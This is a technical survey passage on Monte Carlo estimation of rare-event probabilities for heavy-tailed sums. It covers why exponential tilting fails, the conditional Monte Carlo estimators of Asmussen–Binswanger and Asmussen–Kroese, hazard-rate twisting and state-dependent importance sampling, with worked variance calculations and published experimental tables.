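Truncating the summands at some level b makes M(θ) finite, so the tilt exists. But it discards every outcome in which a summand exceeds b, and these outcomes may make up nearly all of the rare event. In the same Pareto example, truncation at b = u leaves only the cases where the sum exceeds two million and neither summand does. Their probability is 7 × 10^-12, so an accurate simulation of the truncated problem would capture only seven millionths of the probability being estimated.

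A higher truncation level b discards less of the probability but requires a weaker tilt. The discarded share is about u/b, so keeping the bias to 1% requires b = 100u. The factor exp(θx) must then stay manageable up to b, which is 200 million here, so θ must be small enough that exp(θu) is only about 1.18. A draw just above the threshold therefore has weight 0.86, whereas an efficient sampler would give it a weight near 10^-6. The relative variance is 0.63/p, compared with 1/p for crude Monte Carlo. Truncating at 10u reduces it to about 0.07/p but raises the bias to 10%.

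Juneja and Murthy tilt bounded summands, but only for the residual part of the event, in which no single summand exceeds the threshold. Another option is to multiply the density by exp(θ min(x, u)), which stops growing at the threshold u and keeps the whole tail. The resulting importance sampler can work, but it is no longer an exponential tilt.

### Imitating the conditional distribution

Asmussen and colleagues found that replacing the tilt with a direct imitation of the conditional distribution given the event fails even in very simple cases. The approach seemed plausible if tilting succeeds because the tilted distribution resembles the conditional one, and by 2000 limit theorems described the conditional distribution for several heavy-tailed problems.

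Their first counterexample involves the sum. The single-big-jump principle suggests drawing X1 from its distribution conditional on exceeding u and the other summands from their original distribution. This sampler never produces an outcome in which the sum exceeds u but no single summand does, so the estimate converges to the wrong value.

Choosing at random which summand makes the jump does not solve this problem. The weight is n P(X1 > u) on every draw except the very rare ones with two jumps, so the simulation returns the first-order rule with almost no sampling error, even for the lognormal sums on which that rule is badly wrong.

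The second counterexample has one variable, X, with Weibull tail exp(-x^k) and k < 1. Given that X exceeds a high u, the excess X - u divided by u^(1-k)/k is approximately a standard exponential variable. Sampling the excess from that exponential distribution gives an estimator with infinite variance for every u, even though the sampler can produce every value above u. The true excess has a heavier tail than the exponential, so the weights grow without limit.

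Infinite variance does less practical damage in this case than the theorem suggests. With k = 1/2 and u = 400, the probability is exp(-20) = 2.1 × 10^-9 and the exponential excess has mean 40. The weight stays within 3% of the true probability for any excess up to 80. It reaches four times that probability only at an excess of 400, and only one draw in 22,000 has a larger excess. A thousand draws will nearly always give an answer within 1% of the truth, so an estimator with infinite variance can still be useful.

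The other counterexamples of Asmussen and colleagues concern the probability that a random walk with downward drift ever exceeds a level x. In insurance, this is the probability of ruin from an initial reserve x. Given that the walk exceeds x, it behaves normally until one jump carries it over the level, at a random time T whose limiting distribution is known. Asmussen and colleagues drew T from that distribution and forced the walk to cross at time T. One version allowed earlier crossings and the other excluded them.

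| Step distribution | Earlier crossings allowed | Earlier crossings excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Lognormal or Weibull (k < 1) | infinite variance | infinite variance |
| Pareto, α > 2 | not logarithmically efficient | infinite variance |
| Pareto, 1 < α ≤ 2 | left open; they conjectured failure | infinite variance |

In the lognormal and Weibull cases, the cause is the same as in the second counterexample. The limiting distribution of T is exponential, but late crossings are more common than they would be under that distribution. For Pareto steps with earlier crossings excluded, the proof uses paths on which a large jump ends just below the level and a small step completes the crossing. These paths are too rare to affect the limit theorem, but their weights are large enough to make the variance infinite.

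Asmussen and colleagues concluded that importance sampling based on large-deviations arguments is less promising for heavy tails than for light ones, but the same paper contains an efficient importance sampler of a different design.

### The left tail of a lognormal sum

Exponential tilting fails for heavy-tailed summands only when the event lies on the side of the heavy tail. A positive variable X has a finite E[exp(-θX)] for every θ > 0, however heavy its right tail, because exp(-θX) never exceeds 1. *Exponential tilting of subweibull distributions* (2024) states more generally that a nonnegative heavy-tailed variable can be tilted by any negative parameter but by no positive one.

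Asmussen, Jensen and Rojas-Nandayapa (2014), in *Exponential Family Techniques for the Lognormal Left Tail*, use negative tilts to estimate the probability that a lognormal sum is unusually small. They are motivated by portfolios of assets, where a small sum means a large loss. A sum of positive terms can be small only if every term is small, so the rare event again depends on all the terms, and a tilt that shrinks them all is appropriate.

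The normalising constant E[exp(-θX)] has no closed form for a lognormal X, so they approximate it and correct the approximation by simulation. Sampling from the tilted density by drawing ordinary lognormals and keeping each with probability exp(-θX) is slow, because a strong tilt rejects nearly all of them. They draw candidates from a suitable gamma distribution instead, and the probability of accepting each candidate tends to 1 as θ grows.

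They prove that the resulting estimator is logarithmically efficient in mean squared error as the threshold falls to zero. In one test, they estimate the probability that the sum of four lognormals with σ = 0.25, which has mean 4.13, falls below 2.6. With 100,000 draws they obtain 1.61 × 10^-4, with a stated uncertainty of about 1%. Crude Monte Carlo would produce the event about 16 times in the same number of draws. The smallest probability they simulate is about one in ten thousand, so the case for using the method at one in a billion depends on the theorem.

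A successful tilt on the left tail therefore says nothing about the right tail of the same sum.

### Wrong estimates with small error bars

Tilting can also fail on light-tailed problems when the event can happen in more than one way. Let X be standard normal and let the event be that X is above 4 or below -4.2. The event has probability 4.5 × 10^-5, of which the lower part contributes 1.3 × 10^-5. Tilting towards the upper part means sampling from a normal distribution with mean 4. Under that distribution, a draw below -4.2 has probability 1.2 × 10^-16, so in practice no run will contain one. Ten thousand draws will give an estimate of about 3.2 × 10^-5, which is 30% too low, with a reported standard error of 2%.

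The true variance of a single draw is 3.7 million, about 80 billion times that of crude Monte Carlo. Nearly all of it comes from draws with weights above 10^10, which are so rare that they never occur in practice. The sample variance is computed from the same draws as the estimate, so it leaves them out too.

Glasserman and Wang (1997), in *Counterexamples in importance sampling for large deviations probabilities*, construct light-tailed problems of this type. In some, the variance of the standard large-deviations sampler falls more slowly than that of crude Monte Carlo. In others, it is infinite or rises as the event becomes rarer. They remedy this by giving explicit weight to the less likely routes. For sums of independent variables, Sadowsky's conditions explain why the problem does not arise for the one-sided event S > u. The most likely point of the event is at its edge, and the rest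 of the event lies beyond that edge, where the weights are smaller.

Choi and Glynn (2025), in *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations*, analyse what a poorly chosen sampler returns before it converges. They let the number of draws grow exponentially with the size of the problem, but too slowly for accuracy. The estimator then either returns zero or settles near the probability of a smaller event, which contains only the outcomes a run of that length can reach. A rule that stops sampling when the relative sample variance is small can therefore end the run too early.

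Theoretical variance can instead overstate the number of draws needed, as in the Weibull example. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2018), in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*, propose a measure based on D, the average of ln(L/p) under the original distribution conditional on the event. They show that about exp(D) draws are necessary and sufficient, provided ln L does not vary much around its average. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) stresses that their bounds depend on this variation as well as on D. For the two exponentials above, exp(D) is about 14, close to the relative variance of 17. For the Weibull example, D is only 0.002, although the variance is infinite.

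Computing D requires knowing the distribution that the simulation is meant to explore, so D cannot replace the sample variance in practice. Chatterjee and Diaconis also prove that the usual variance test is unsound in principle. For any tolerance ε, a simulation will very probably pass the test within some number of draws that depends only on ε, however hard the problem is. This result gives little practical guidance, because the theorem's bound on that number is around 10^303 for ε = 0.1, and the theorem concerns absolute rather than relative variance. The two-sided normal example is more worrying for a practitioner, because a run of ordinary length passes the test with a wrong answer.

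## Conditional Monte Carlo for heavy-tailed sums, 1997 to 2006

The first efficient simulation method for heavy-tailed sums used conditional Monte Carlo, which samples from the original distribution and calculates part of the problem exactly. The exact calculation has to account for the big jump, the single large term that makes the sum large. If the jump can also occur among the simulated values, the method is hardly better than counting how often the simulated sum exceeds the threshold.

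### The obvious conditional estimator

Write F̄(x) for P(X > x). The obvious plan is to draw X1, ..., X(n-1), add them up to get S, and record the exact probability that the last summand carries the total over the threshold:

Z = F̄(u - S), which equals 1 if S is already above u.

For the two variables with tail 1/(1 + x) and u = 98, the true probability is 0.0209. A typical draw such as X1 = 1 gives Z = 1/98, or 0.0102, about half the true probability. The other half comes from the 1% of draws in which X1 exceeds 98 and Z equals 1. The estimator therefore calculates the probability of a jump in X2 but estimates the probability of a jump in X1 by crude Monte Carlo. Its relative variance is 23, compared with 47 for crude Monte Carlo.

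Raising the threshold u does not help. Asmussen and colleagues prove this in one line by noting that Z is 1 whenever X1 > u, so E[Z²] is at least F̄(u), while p² is only about n² F̄(u)². With n subexponential summands, n - 1 of them can still exceed u on their own, so the method removes only about 1/n of the variance.

The failure is hard to notice in practice. In *Simulation of Ruin Probabilities for Subexponential Claims*, Asmussen and Binswanger (1997) estimated an insurer's probability of ruin, which equals the tail probability of a sum with a random number of terms. In one test, the exact value was 4.7 × 10^-4. A thousand draws of the obvious estimator gave 8.2 × 10^-5, nearly six times too low, with a 95% confidence interval of only about 4% either way. They also measured efficiency by comparing the logarithms of their estimates of the standard deviation and the probability. By this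 measure, the obvious estimator appeared logarithmically efficient when its estimates were wrong, although it performed no better than crude Monte Carlo when they were right.

### Discarding the largest value

Asmussen and Binswanger's solution is to simulate all n summands and then throw away the one that matters most:

1. Draw X1, ..., Xn from the original distribution.
2. Discard the largest value. Let m be the largest of the remaining n - 1 values and R their sum.
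3. Record Z = F̄(max(m, u - R)) / F̄(m).

Given the remaining values, the discarded value is known only to exceed m. Its conditional probability of exceeding a level x ≥ m is therefore F̄(x)/F̄(m). The original sum exceeds u exactly when the discarded value exceeds u - R. A single big jump in step 1 does not affect Z, because step 2 removes it.

The efficiency proof in Asmussen and colleagues needs one bound on Z and one density. If m ≤ u/n, then R is at most (n - 1)u/n, so u - R is at least u/n. If m is larger than u/n, then so is max(m, u - R). Hence Z ≤ F̄(u/n)/F̄(m) in both cases. The density of m is at most n(n - 1) F̄(m) f(m). Using the first bound for m up to u/2, and Z ≤ 1 above that, gives

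E[Z²] ≤ n(n - 1) [F̄(u/n)² ln(1/F̄(u/2)) + F̄(u/2)²/2].

For a regularly varying tail, F̄(u/n) is about n^α F̄(u), and F̄(u/2) is about 2^α F̄(u). The estimator's second moment is therefore at most a constant times p² ln(1/p), so the estimator is logarithmically efficient. The published theorem assumes α > 1. Asmussen and Binswanger considered the estimator the first efficient solution to any rare-event problem with heavy tails.

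The logarithm in the bound is real, as the running example shows even though its α is 1. The smaller of the two values, m, has density 2/(1 + m)³. The estimator is (1 + m)/(1 + u - m) when m ≤ u/2 and 1 otherwise. Integrating its square gives

E[Z²] = [2 ln(u + 1) + 8 - 2(u + 2)/(u + 1)] / (u + 2)².

At u = 98, the relative variance is 2.5. For large u it is about (ln u + 1)/2, which reaches 11 at a probability of one in a billion. The relative error is therefore small but unbounded. In this example, only part of the remaining variance comes from the chance that another big jump survives among the values kept, which is the explanation Rojas-Nandayapa gives. Draws with both values above 49 contribute 0.9 to the relative second moment, which is 3.5 at u = 98. The rest comes from dividing by F̄(m), since increasing m from 1 to 10 raises Z from 0.020 to 0.124.

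For lognormal tails, Asmussen and Binswanger refer to a proof of logarithmic efficiency in Binswanger's doctoral thesis. For Weibull tails exp(-x^k) with k < 1, they show that the property fails. With two summands, Z equals 1 whenever both exceed u/2, so

E[Z²] ≥ exp(-2(u/2)^k) = exp(-2^(1-k) u^k),

whereas logarithmic efficiency requires a decay rate of exp(-2u^k).

They add that the method still works well on Weibull data, and a numerical example suggests why. With k = 1/2 and u = 400, the sum exceeds u with probability 4.4 × 10^-9, and both summands exceed 200 with probability 5.2 × 10^-13. The latter event makes the relative variance at least 27,000, but it accounts for only about 0.01% of the probability being estimated. A run of ordinary length will almost certainly not sample this event, and missing it barely changes the estimate.

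### Requiring one summand to be the largest

In 2006, Asmussen and Kroese, in *Improved Algorithms for Rare Event Simulation with Heavy Tails*, found a simpler estimator with a much smaller variance. Let Mn be the largest of the n summands. Exactly one summand is the largest (ties have probability zero for continuous variables), and by symmetry each is equally likely to be the largest when the sum exceeds u. Therefore

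P(Sn > u) = n P(Sn > u, Mn = Xn).

Now draw only X1, ..., X(n-1), with sum S(n-1) and maximum M(n-1). For the event on the right, Xn has to exceed M(n-1) in order to be the largest, and it has to exceed u - S(n-1) in order to carry the sum over the threshold. Taking the conditional probability gives

Z = n F̄(max(M(n-1), u - S(n-1))).

Each draw requires generating n - 1 random numbers, computing their sum and maximum, and evaluating the tail once. If X1 makes the big jump, the obvious estimator returns 1. The Asmussen–Kroese estimator returns at most n F̄(X1), because it counts only cases where Xn is even larger. The factor n compensates for leaving out jumps in the other summands.

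For the running example, Z = 2/(1 + max(X1, u - X1)). At u = 98, it is 0.0202 at X1 = 0, rises to 0.04 at X1 = 49, and falls again, reaching 0.010 at X1 = 200. No draw can exceed twice the true probability. The second moment splits at u/2:

E[Z²] = 4 ∫₀^(u/2) dx / [(1 + x)² (1 + u - x)²] + 4 ∫_(u/2)^∞ dx / (1 + x)⁴.

The first integrand is symmetric about u/2, so its integral is half of the one from 0 to u. With a = 1 + x and c = u + 2, partial fractions turn 1/(a²(c - a)²) into

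(1/c²) [1/a² + 1/(c - a)²] + (2/c³) [1/a + 1/(c - a)].

Integrating gives u/((u + 1)c²) + 2 ln(u + 1)/c³ for the half range, and the other integral is 8/(3c³). Altogether,

E[Z²] = (4/c²) [u/(u + 1) + 2 ln(u + 1)/c + 8/(3c)].

The squared probability is (4/c²)[1 + ln(u + 1)/c]². Subtracting it cancels the terms in ln(u + 1)/c and leaves

Var(Z) = (4/c²) [8/(3c) - 1/(u + 1) - (ln(u + 1))²/c²].

At u = 98, the bracketed term is 0.0145. Dividing the variance by the squared probability, 4.38 × 10^-4, gives a relative variance of 0.013. For large u, the bracketed term is approximately 8/(3c) - 1/c, so the relative variance is about 5/(3(u + 2)) and tends to zero.

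| Estimator | Relative variance at u = 98 | For large u | At p = 10^-9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crude Monte Carlo | 47 | u/2 | 10^9 |
| Obvious conditional estimator | 23 | u/4 | 5 × 10^8 |
| Asmussen–Binswanger | 2.5 | (ln u + 1)/2 | 11 |
| Asmussen–Kroese | 0.013 | 5/(3u) | 8 × 10^-10 |

When the probability is one in a billion, a single Asmussen–Kroese draw typically has an error of about 0.003%, but the first-order rule n F̄(u) has an error of only about one part in a hundred million. It would take some eight million draws to do better. At u = 98, where the rule is 3.4% too low, about a dozen draws match its accuracy. Simulation is thus most useful at moderate thresholds, or for distributions on which the rule is poor. For the two standard lognormals at u = 133, where the rule is 7% too low, the estimator's relative variance, computed by numerical integration, is about 0.02, so the average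 of a thousand draws has a standard error of about 0.5%.

### Proofs and conditions

Asmussen and Kroese proved that their estimator has bounded relative error for regularly varying tails with any index α > 0, the first such result for heavy tails. They split the second moment by whether the largest simulated value exceeds u/2 and, if not, whether the second largest exceeds a small fraction of u. They bounded each part by a constant times F̄(u)².

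A shorter argument uses an observation from *Improving the Asmussen–Kroese-Type Simulation Estimators* that Z is never larger than n F̄(u/n). The reason is that max(M(n-1), u - S(n-1)) is smallest when all the simulated values equal u/n. Since E[Z²] is at most the largest value of Z times its mean p,

E[Z²]/p² ≤ n F̄(u/n)/p → n^α.

The limit follows from F̄(u/n) ≈ n^α F̄(u) and p ≈ n F̄(u). In the running example, the limit bounds the relative variance by about 1, which is enough to prove the theorem but greatly understates the estimator's accuracy.

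The relative error in fact vanishes, as Hartinger and Kortschak showed in 2009. Asmussen and Kortschak (2012), in *On Error Rates in Rare Event Simulation with Heavy Tails*, found the exact rate. For α < 2, the relative variance is asymptotically (n - 1) k F̄(u), where

k = α ∫₀^∞ [max(1 - y, y)^(-α) - 1]² y^(-α-1) dy.

Here y is one simulated value divided by u. The bracket is the relative change in Z when that value is yu and the others are negligible, and the factor outside the bracket comes from the value's density. For α = 1 the integral is 5/3, which matches the hand calculation. For α > 2, X has finite variance and the relative variance falls faster, like (n - 1) α² Var(X)/u².

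Lognormal tails require a different argument, because F̄(u/n)/F̄(u) is unbounded. Rojas-Nandayapa credits the proof of bounded relative error to Hartinger and Kortschak in 2006 and gives his own version. For a simulated value y between some fixed level and u/2, the ratio F̄(u - y)/F̄(u) grows no faster than a power of y. All moments of a lognormal variable are finite, so the mean squared ratio stays bounded. Draws whose maximum exceeds a fixed fraction of u, say u/(2n), contribute a term of order F̄(u/(2n))³ to the second moment, which is eventually much smaller than F̄(u)².

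For Weibull tails, the proof works only when k is less than ln(3/2)/ln 2, about 0.585. Two summands are enough to see where this number comes from. When X1 is near u/2, Z is about 2 exp(-(u/2)^k), and the chance of such a draw is about exp(-(u/2)^k). Up to slowly changing factors, the contribution to E[Z²] is therefore

exp(-3(u/2)^k) = exp(-3 · 2^(-k) u^k).

To be efficient for a Weibull tail exp(-u^k), the Asmussen–Kroese estimator needs a second moment that falls at least as fast as exp(-2u^k), which requires 2^(1+k) ≤ 3. The corresponding condition for the Asmussen–Binswanger estimator is 2^(1+k) ≤ 2, which no positive k satisfies. Asmussen and Kroese proved that their estimator is logarithmically efficient below the critical shape, at which 2^(1+k) = 3, and noted that the condition on k is necessary. Asmussen and Kortschak report that the estimator's relative error vanishes below the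 same shape.

Near the critical shape, these limits are poor approximations at ordinary thresholds. With k = 1/2 and u = 400, the asymptotic formula gives a relative variance of 0.013, but numerical integration gives 0.16. Most of the variance comes from values of X1 above about 80, which occur once in 8,000 draws. Even so, 0.16 is far below the Asmussen–Binswanger estimator's relative variance of 27,000 at the same threshold.

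### Sums with many terms

The earlier guarantee that conditioning never raises the variance does not ensure that the Asmussen–Kroese estimator improves on crude Monte Carlo. The estimator is the conditional expectation of n times the indicator of a smaller event, in which the last summand is also the largest, rather than of the original event's indicator. That variable has variance np - p², so the estimator's variance can in principle be about n times that of crude Monte Carlo. *Improving the Asmussen–Kroese-Type Simulation Estimators* warns that for large n the estimator need not be better than crude simulation.

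The ten lognormals with log-variance 0.1, from the earlier table of sums, show how this happens even when n is moderate. At u = 16, nine ordinary summands total about 9.5, so the tenth would have to exceed 6.5. Z is then about 1.4 × 10^-8, while the true probability is at least 1.3 × 10^-6. Z can be as large as 0.69, which happens when every simulated summand is 1.6. Nearly all of the estimate must come from draws in which several summands are moderately large, and the estimator does not make such draws more frequent. The proof of bounded relative error still applies because the distribution is lognormal, but a user who relied on it at this threshold would usually get an estimate that is far too low.

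### The 2006 experiments

Asmussen and Kroese tested the estimators on the M/G/1 queue, a standard model with one server, arrivals at random times and service times of any distribution. In the long run, a customer's waiting time has the same distribution as X1 + ... + XN, where N is random with

P(N = j) = (1 - ρ) ρ^j for j = 0, 1, 2, ...

and ρ is the fraction of time the server is busy. The ruin problem of 1997 has the same form. The summands had tail (1 + x)^(-α) with α = 0.5 or 1.5, and ρ was 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. The thresholds were those at which the first-order approximation ρ F̄(u)/(1 - ρ) equals 10^-2, 10^-5, 10^-8 and 10^-11. Each estimator received ten million draws. Since an empty sum cannot exceed u, the simulations used only values N ≥ 1 and multiplied the result by ρ.

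The main alternatives were the 1997 estimator and a 2002 importance sampler by Juneja and Shahabuddin that makes the tail of every summand heavier. Asmussen and Kroese also tried importance sampling on the last summand alone, using the same identity as their conditional estimator. In a report with the same title, Asmussen and Kroese (2004) included a cruder sampler that lowers α for all the summands. The table gives the half-width of the 95% confidence interval as a percentage of the estimate, for α = 0.5 and ρ = 0.5.

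| Estimator | 10^-2 | 10^-5 | 10^-8 | 10^-11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asmussen–Kroese | 0.045 | 0.044 | 0.044 | 0.044 |
| Asmussen–Binswanger | 0.111 | 0.144 | 0.146 | 0.153 |
| Importance sampling, last summand only | 0.192 | 0.301 | 0.380 | 0.445 |
| Juneja–Shahabuddin | 0.253 | 0.515 | 0.702 | 0.855 |
| Lower α for all summands (2004) | 1.475 | 1.442 | 8.180 | 3.808 |

In all twelve settings with α = 0.5, the Asmussen–Kroese estimator's variance was roughly 5 to 15 times smaller than the 1997 estimator's and 33 to 529 times smaller than the Juneja–Shahabuddin sampler's. Results for α = 1.5 were similar. The last row is erratic, which suggests that the crudest sampler's error estimates are unreliable.

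These Pareto sums are also easy cases for the first-order approximation. For α = 0.5, it agrees with the simulated probabilities to within about 0.1% at every threshold. For α = 1.5 and ρ = 0.75, it is poor at the lowest threshold, where it gives 0.01 and the simulation gives 0.0153, but it is only 0.4% off where the probability is about 10^-5.

With Weibull summands of shape ρ = 0.25, the half-widths were close to those for Pareto summands. At ρ = 0.75, above the critical value, all the methods deteriorated. The Asmussen–Kroese half-width grew from 0.14% at the lowest threshold to 44% at the highest, and the Juneja–Shahabuddin half-width grew from 0.19% to 71%. At the highest threshold with ρ = 0.25, however, the Juneja–Shahabuddin half-width was smaller, at 1.9% against 4.5% for Asmussen–Kroese.

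The Weibull estimates for shapes 0.5 and 0.75 seem to have been swapped in print, so the probabilities should be recomputed before they are used as reference values. For shape 0.5, ρ = 0.25 and a first-order value of 10^-11, allowing for the ordinary summands raises the probability by about 3%, to 1.03 × 10^-11. The paper lists 1.67 × 10^-11 for this case and 1.03 × 10^-11 for shape 0.75. If the estimates were swapped, the probability in the case with the 44% half-width is about 2.6 × 10^-7, not 1.3 × 10^-11. Crude Monte Carlo would then have had a half-width of about 106% in that case, so the conditional estimator retained little of its advantage near the border with light tails.

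### A random number of summands

The Pareto half-widths stay at 0.044% however rare the event, although the relative error vanishes when n is fixed. The reason is the random number of terms. Given N, the estimator is almost exactly N F̄(u), so its relative variance is that of N, which for values N ≥ 1 equals ρ. With ρ = 0.5 and ten million draws, this predicts a half-width of 1.96 √(0.5/10^7), or 0.044%. (The published tables do not label their entries as percentages, but the calculation matches only if they are.)

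Asmussen and Kroese removed this variation with a control variate, a quantity that is correlated with the estimator and has a known mean. They replaced Z with

Z - b(N - E[N]),

and estimated the best coefficient b from the simulation. For α = 0.5 and ρ = 0.5, the half-width fell from 0.044% to less than 0.0005% at 10^-5 and below, a variance reduction of more than 7,000. The same correction reduced the half-width of the Juneja–Shahabuddin sampler only from 0.855% to 0.761% at 10^-11, because most of that sampler's variance comes from the summands.

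Stratification, which fixes in advance how many draws use each value of N, performed about as well. For ρ = 0.75, however, its half-width stopped falling at 0.005% because all values of N above 16 shared one stratum. The variation of N within that stratum accounts for all the remaining error.

When N is random, the theorems also need a condition on N, because very long sums could dominate the variance. For the Asmussen–Kroese estimator with regularly varying tails, a finite E[N^(2α+4)] is essentially enough. Geometric and Poisson distributions have finite moments of every order, so they satisfy this condition for every α. For Weibull tails, Asmussen and Kroese proved their result only for fixed n.

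### What the method needs

Three properties of the problem make the conditional probability in the Asmussen–Kroese estimator easy to calculate.

Because the summands are independent, Xn has tail F̄ whatever values the others take. If they were dependent, one would need the tail of Xn conditional on the others, which may have no usable formula.

The tail F̄ of a single summand can also be computed to good relative accuracy, both far out and near the centre. Pareto and Weibull tails have simple formulas, and the lognormal tail can be written using the normal distribution function. Asmussen and Binswanger used the same function to write the integrated lognormal tail they needed for their ruin problem. A data set or a program that only generates values of X does not provide F̄, and extrapolating it from samples would bring back the error that the method is meant to avoid.

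Finally, the event depends on the summands through their total, so once the other values are known, Sn > u is just a lower limit on Xn. For a general function of many inputs, the values of Xn that produce the event may form a complicated set that may take many evaluations of the function to find for each draw.

Identical distributions are convenient but not necessary. Rojas-Nandayapa chooses an index K at random, with probability q_k proportional to P(X_k > u), and simulates every summand except X_K. If M and S are the maximum and sum of the simulated values, the estimator is

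P(X_K > max(M, u - S) | K, M, S) / q_K.

For identically distributed summands, q_K = 1/n, and the formula reduces to the original estimator. Rojas-Nandayapa proves bounded relative error for independent lognormals with different parameters and for independent regularly varying summands with different indices. The probabilities q_k assign most of the draws to the summands with the heaviest tails, which are most likely to produce the big jump.

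## Importance sampling redesigned for heavy tails, 2002 to 2014

Conditional Monte Carlo works well when the event depends on the sum of independent variables with a known tail. Queueing and insurance models often involve a harder problem, which is to estimate the probability that a random walk ever crosses a high level, with no limit on the number of steps. Importance sampling extends more easily to such problems if the sampling distribution suits a single big jump. The first successful designs gave every summand a heavier tail, and later ones left most of them unchanged.

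### Tilting by the hazard

Juneja and Shahabuddin's sampler of 2002 replaces x in the tilting factor exp(θx) with the cumulative hazard Λ(x) = -ln P(X > x). This is called hazard-rate twisting. In the notation of Hult and Svensson (2009), in *On importance sampling with mixtures for random walks with heavy tails*, the new density is

f_θ(x) = exp(θΛ(x)) f(x) / ∫ exp(θΛ(y)) f(y) dy, with 0 < θ < 1.

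For every continuous distribution, Λ(X) is a standard exponential variable, so the integral is finite and equals 1/(1 - θ). Hazard-rate twisting is therefore ordinary exponential tilting applied after a change of variable that makes the tail exponential.

For a Pareto variable with tail (1 + x)^(-α), the hazard is α ln(1 + x) and the tilting factor is (1 + x)^(αθ). The twisted density is

f_θ(x) = α(1 - θ) (1 + x)^(-α(1-θ)-1),

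which is again a Pareto density, with the smaller tail index α(1 - θ).

If the simulation draws all n summands from this density, each draw has weight

L = (1 - θ)^(-n) exp(-θ[Λ(X1) + ... + Λ(Xn)]).

The Pareto hazard is concave and starts at zero, so the hazards of the summands add up to at least the hazard of their sum. Whenever the sum exceeds u, the weight is therefore at most (1 - θ)^(-n) exp(-θΛ(u)). This bound is smallest when 1 - θ = n/Λ(u), where it equals (eΛ(u)/n)^n P(X > u). Since p is at least P(X > u), the squared relative error grows no faster than the nth power of ln(1/p). The estimator is thus logarithmically efficient, as Juneja and Shahabuddin proved.

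For two variables with tail 1/(1 + x) and p = 10^-9, this choice lowers the index from 1 to 0.093 and gives a relative variance of about 115. Reaching a relative error of 10% then takes about 11,500 draws, compared with 100 billion for crude Monte Carlo. The Asmussen–Binswanger estimator has a relative variance of 11 on the same problem. Twisting does worse because it makes both summands heavier when only one needs to be large.

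The efficiency theorem allows the new index to be b/ln(1 + u) for any b > 0. Asmussen, Kroese and Rubinstein (2003), in *Heavy Tails, Importance Sampling and Cross–Entropy*, chose b by the cross-entropy method, which selects from a given family the distribution closest to the ideal one in Kullback–Leibler distance. For Pareto variables, the best index is 1 divided by the average of ln(1 + X) under the ideal distribution. This average is 1/α for each of the n - 1 ordinary summands and ln(1 + u) + 1/α for the jump, so the overall average is 1/α + ln(1 + u)/n. The best index is therefore close to n/ln(1 + u), which also minimises the bound above. In tests with n = 2 and α = 1.5, any index between about 0.4 and 2 times this value worked nearly as well.

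Changing the scale of the Pareto variables is much less promising than changing their index. Stretching every summand by a factor γ multiplies the weight by about γ for each ordinary summand and by γ^(-α) for the jump. The second moment therefore changes by a factor of about γ^(n-1-α). When n exceeds α + 1, a large γ makes the estimator worse than crude Monte Carlo.

### A limit on independent, identical steps

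*Importance Sampling Simulation in the Presence of Heavy Tails* (Bassamboo, Juneja and Zeevi, 2005) proved that samplers of this general type cannot be logarithmically efficient for certain random-walk problems. The walk starts at zero and has independent, identically distributed steps with negative mean, and the rare event is that it exceeds u before going below zero.

The theorem assumes tails that behave like powers on a logarithmic scale: ln P(X > x)/ln x tends to -α and ln P(X < -x)/ln x tends to -β, with α and β both above 1. The left tail may also be lighter than any power, in which case β = ∞. The right tail must in addition be asymptotically equal to a subexponential one. "State-independent" means that the sampler draws all the steps independently from one distribution, wherever the walk happens to be. For every such sampler,

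lim sup ln E[Z²] / ln p ≤ 2 - m/(α(1 + m)), where m = min(α, β),

while logarithmic efficiency requires a limit of 2.

If β ≥ α, the bound is 2 - 1/(1 + α). For α = 2 it is 5/3, so the squared relative error grows at least as fast as p^(-1/3), up to slowly changing factors. At p = 10^-9, p^(-1/3) is a thousand, so the squared relative error could be on the order of a thousand, compared with a billion for crude Monte Carlo. The theorem therefore rules out efficiency but allows a very large improvement. Bassamboo and colleagues obtain similar results for the walk's all-time maximum and for the overflow of a single-server queue during a busy period.

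The proof first considers paths on which the first step alone carries the walk above u. To keep their weights small, the sampler must give such jumps a probability δ that is not too small, which leaves at most 1 - δ for all other steps. The proof then considers paths with many ordinary steps before the jump. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, m ordinary steps multiply the second moment by at least about (1 - δ)^(-m), which is 23,000 for δ = 1% and m = 1,000. A moderately large first step can keep the walk above zero for m steps, and the probability of such a step falls only like a power of m, whereas the factor grows exponentially.

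This argument does not apply to P(X1 + ... + Xn > u) with n fixed, because at most n - 1 ordinary steps can accompany the jump. A state-independent sampler with bounded relative error is in fact easy to construct for regularly varying summands. Draw each summand independently, with probability 1 - 1/n from the original distribution and with probability 1/n from that distribution conditional on exceeding u/n. If the sum exceeds u, at least one summand exceeds u/n and contributes a factor of at most n P(X > u/n) to the weight. Each of the others contributes at most n/(n - 1). Hence

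L ≤ n P(X > u/n) (n/(n - 1))^(n-1) ≤ e n P(X > u/n),

and E[Z²]/p² is at most e n^α in the limit. Hult and Svensson, who study sums with fixed n, cite the negative theorem as showing that efficient sampling for heavy-tailed random walks must depend on the state. For their own problem that is not true.

### Sampling that depends on the sum so far

State-dependent samplers stop looking for a jump once it has happened. Dupuis, Leder and Wang, in *Importance Sampling for Sums of Random Variables with Regularly Varying Tails*, draw n nonnegative summands one at a time. Let s be the sum so far and a a constant slightly below 1. While s is at most u, the sampler makes one of two draws for summand k, where k < n:

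- with probability p_k, an ordinary draw from the original distribution;
- with probability q_k = 1 - p_k, a draw from the original distribution conditional on exceeding a(u - s).

If the running sum s is still at most u before the last summand, the sampler draws that summand conditional on its exceeding u - s. Once the sum exceeds u, the sampler draws any remaining summands from their original distribution.

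Dupuis and colleagues calculate the limiting second moment as a function of the probabilities and minimise it. The best choice is

p_k = [(n - k - 1) a^(-α/2) + 1] / [(n - k) a^(-α/2) + 1],

for which E[Z²]/p² tends to [(n - 1) a^(-α/2) + 1]² / n². When a is close to 1, q_k is close to 1/(n - k + 1). With ten summands, the first draw is a jump with probability of about 1/10, the second with probability of about 1/9 if the first was ordinary, and so on, which makes every summand equally likely to be the jump. For n = 10, α = 2 and a = 0.99, the limiting relative variance is 0.018. The relative error is bounded, and moving a closer to 1 brings its limit as close to zero as desired.

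The guarantee fails when a equals 1. For two variables with tail (1 + x)^(-2), the relative variance then grows like u/3, which is about 15,000 at p = 10^-9. This growth comes from ordinary first draws that land just short of u, so the second summand needs to add only a little to reach it. The weight of such a draw can be close to 2. But these outcomes make up only about 0.002% of the probability, so a run that misses them still gives a good estimate.

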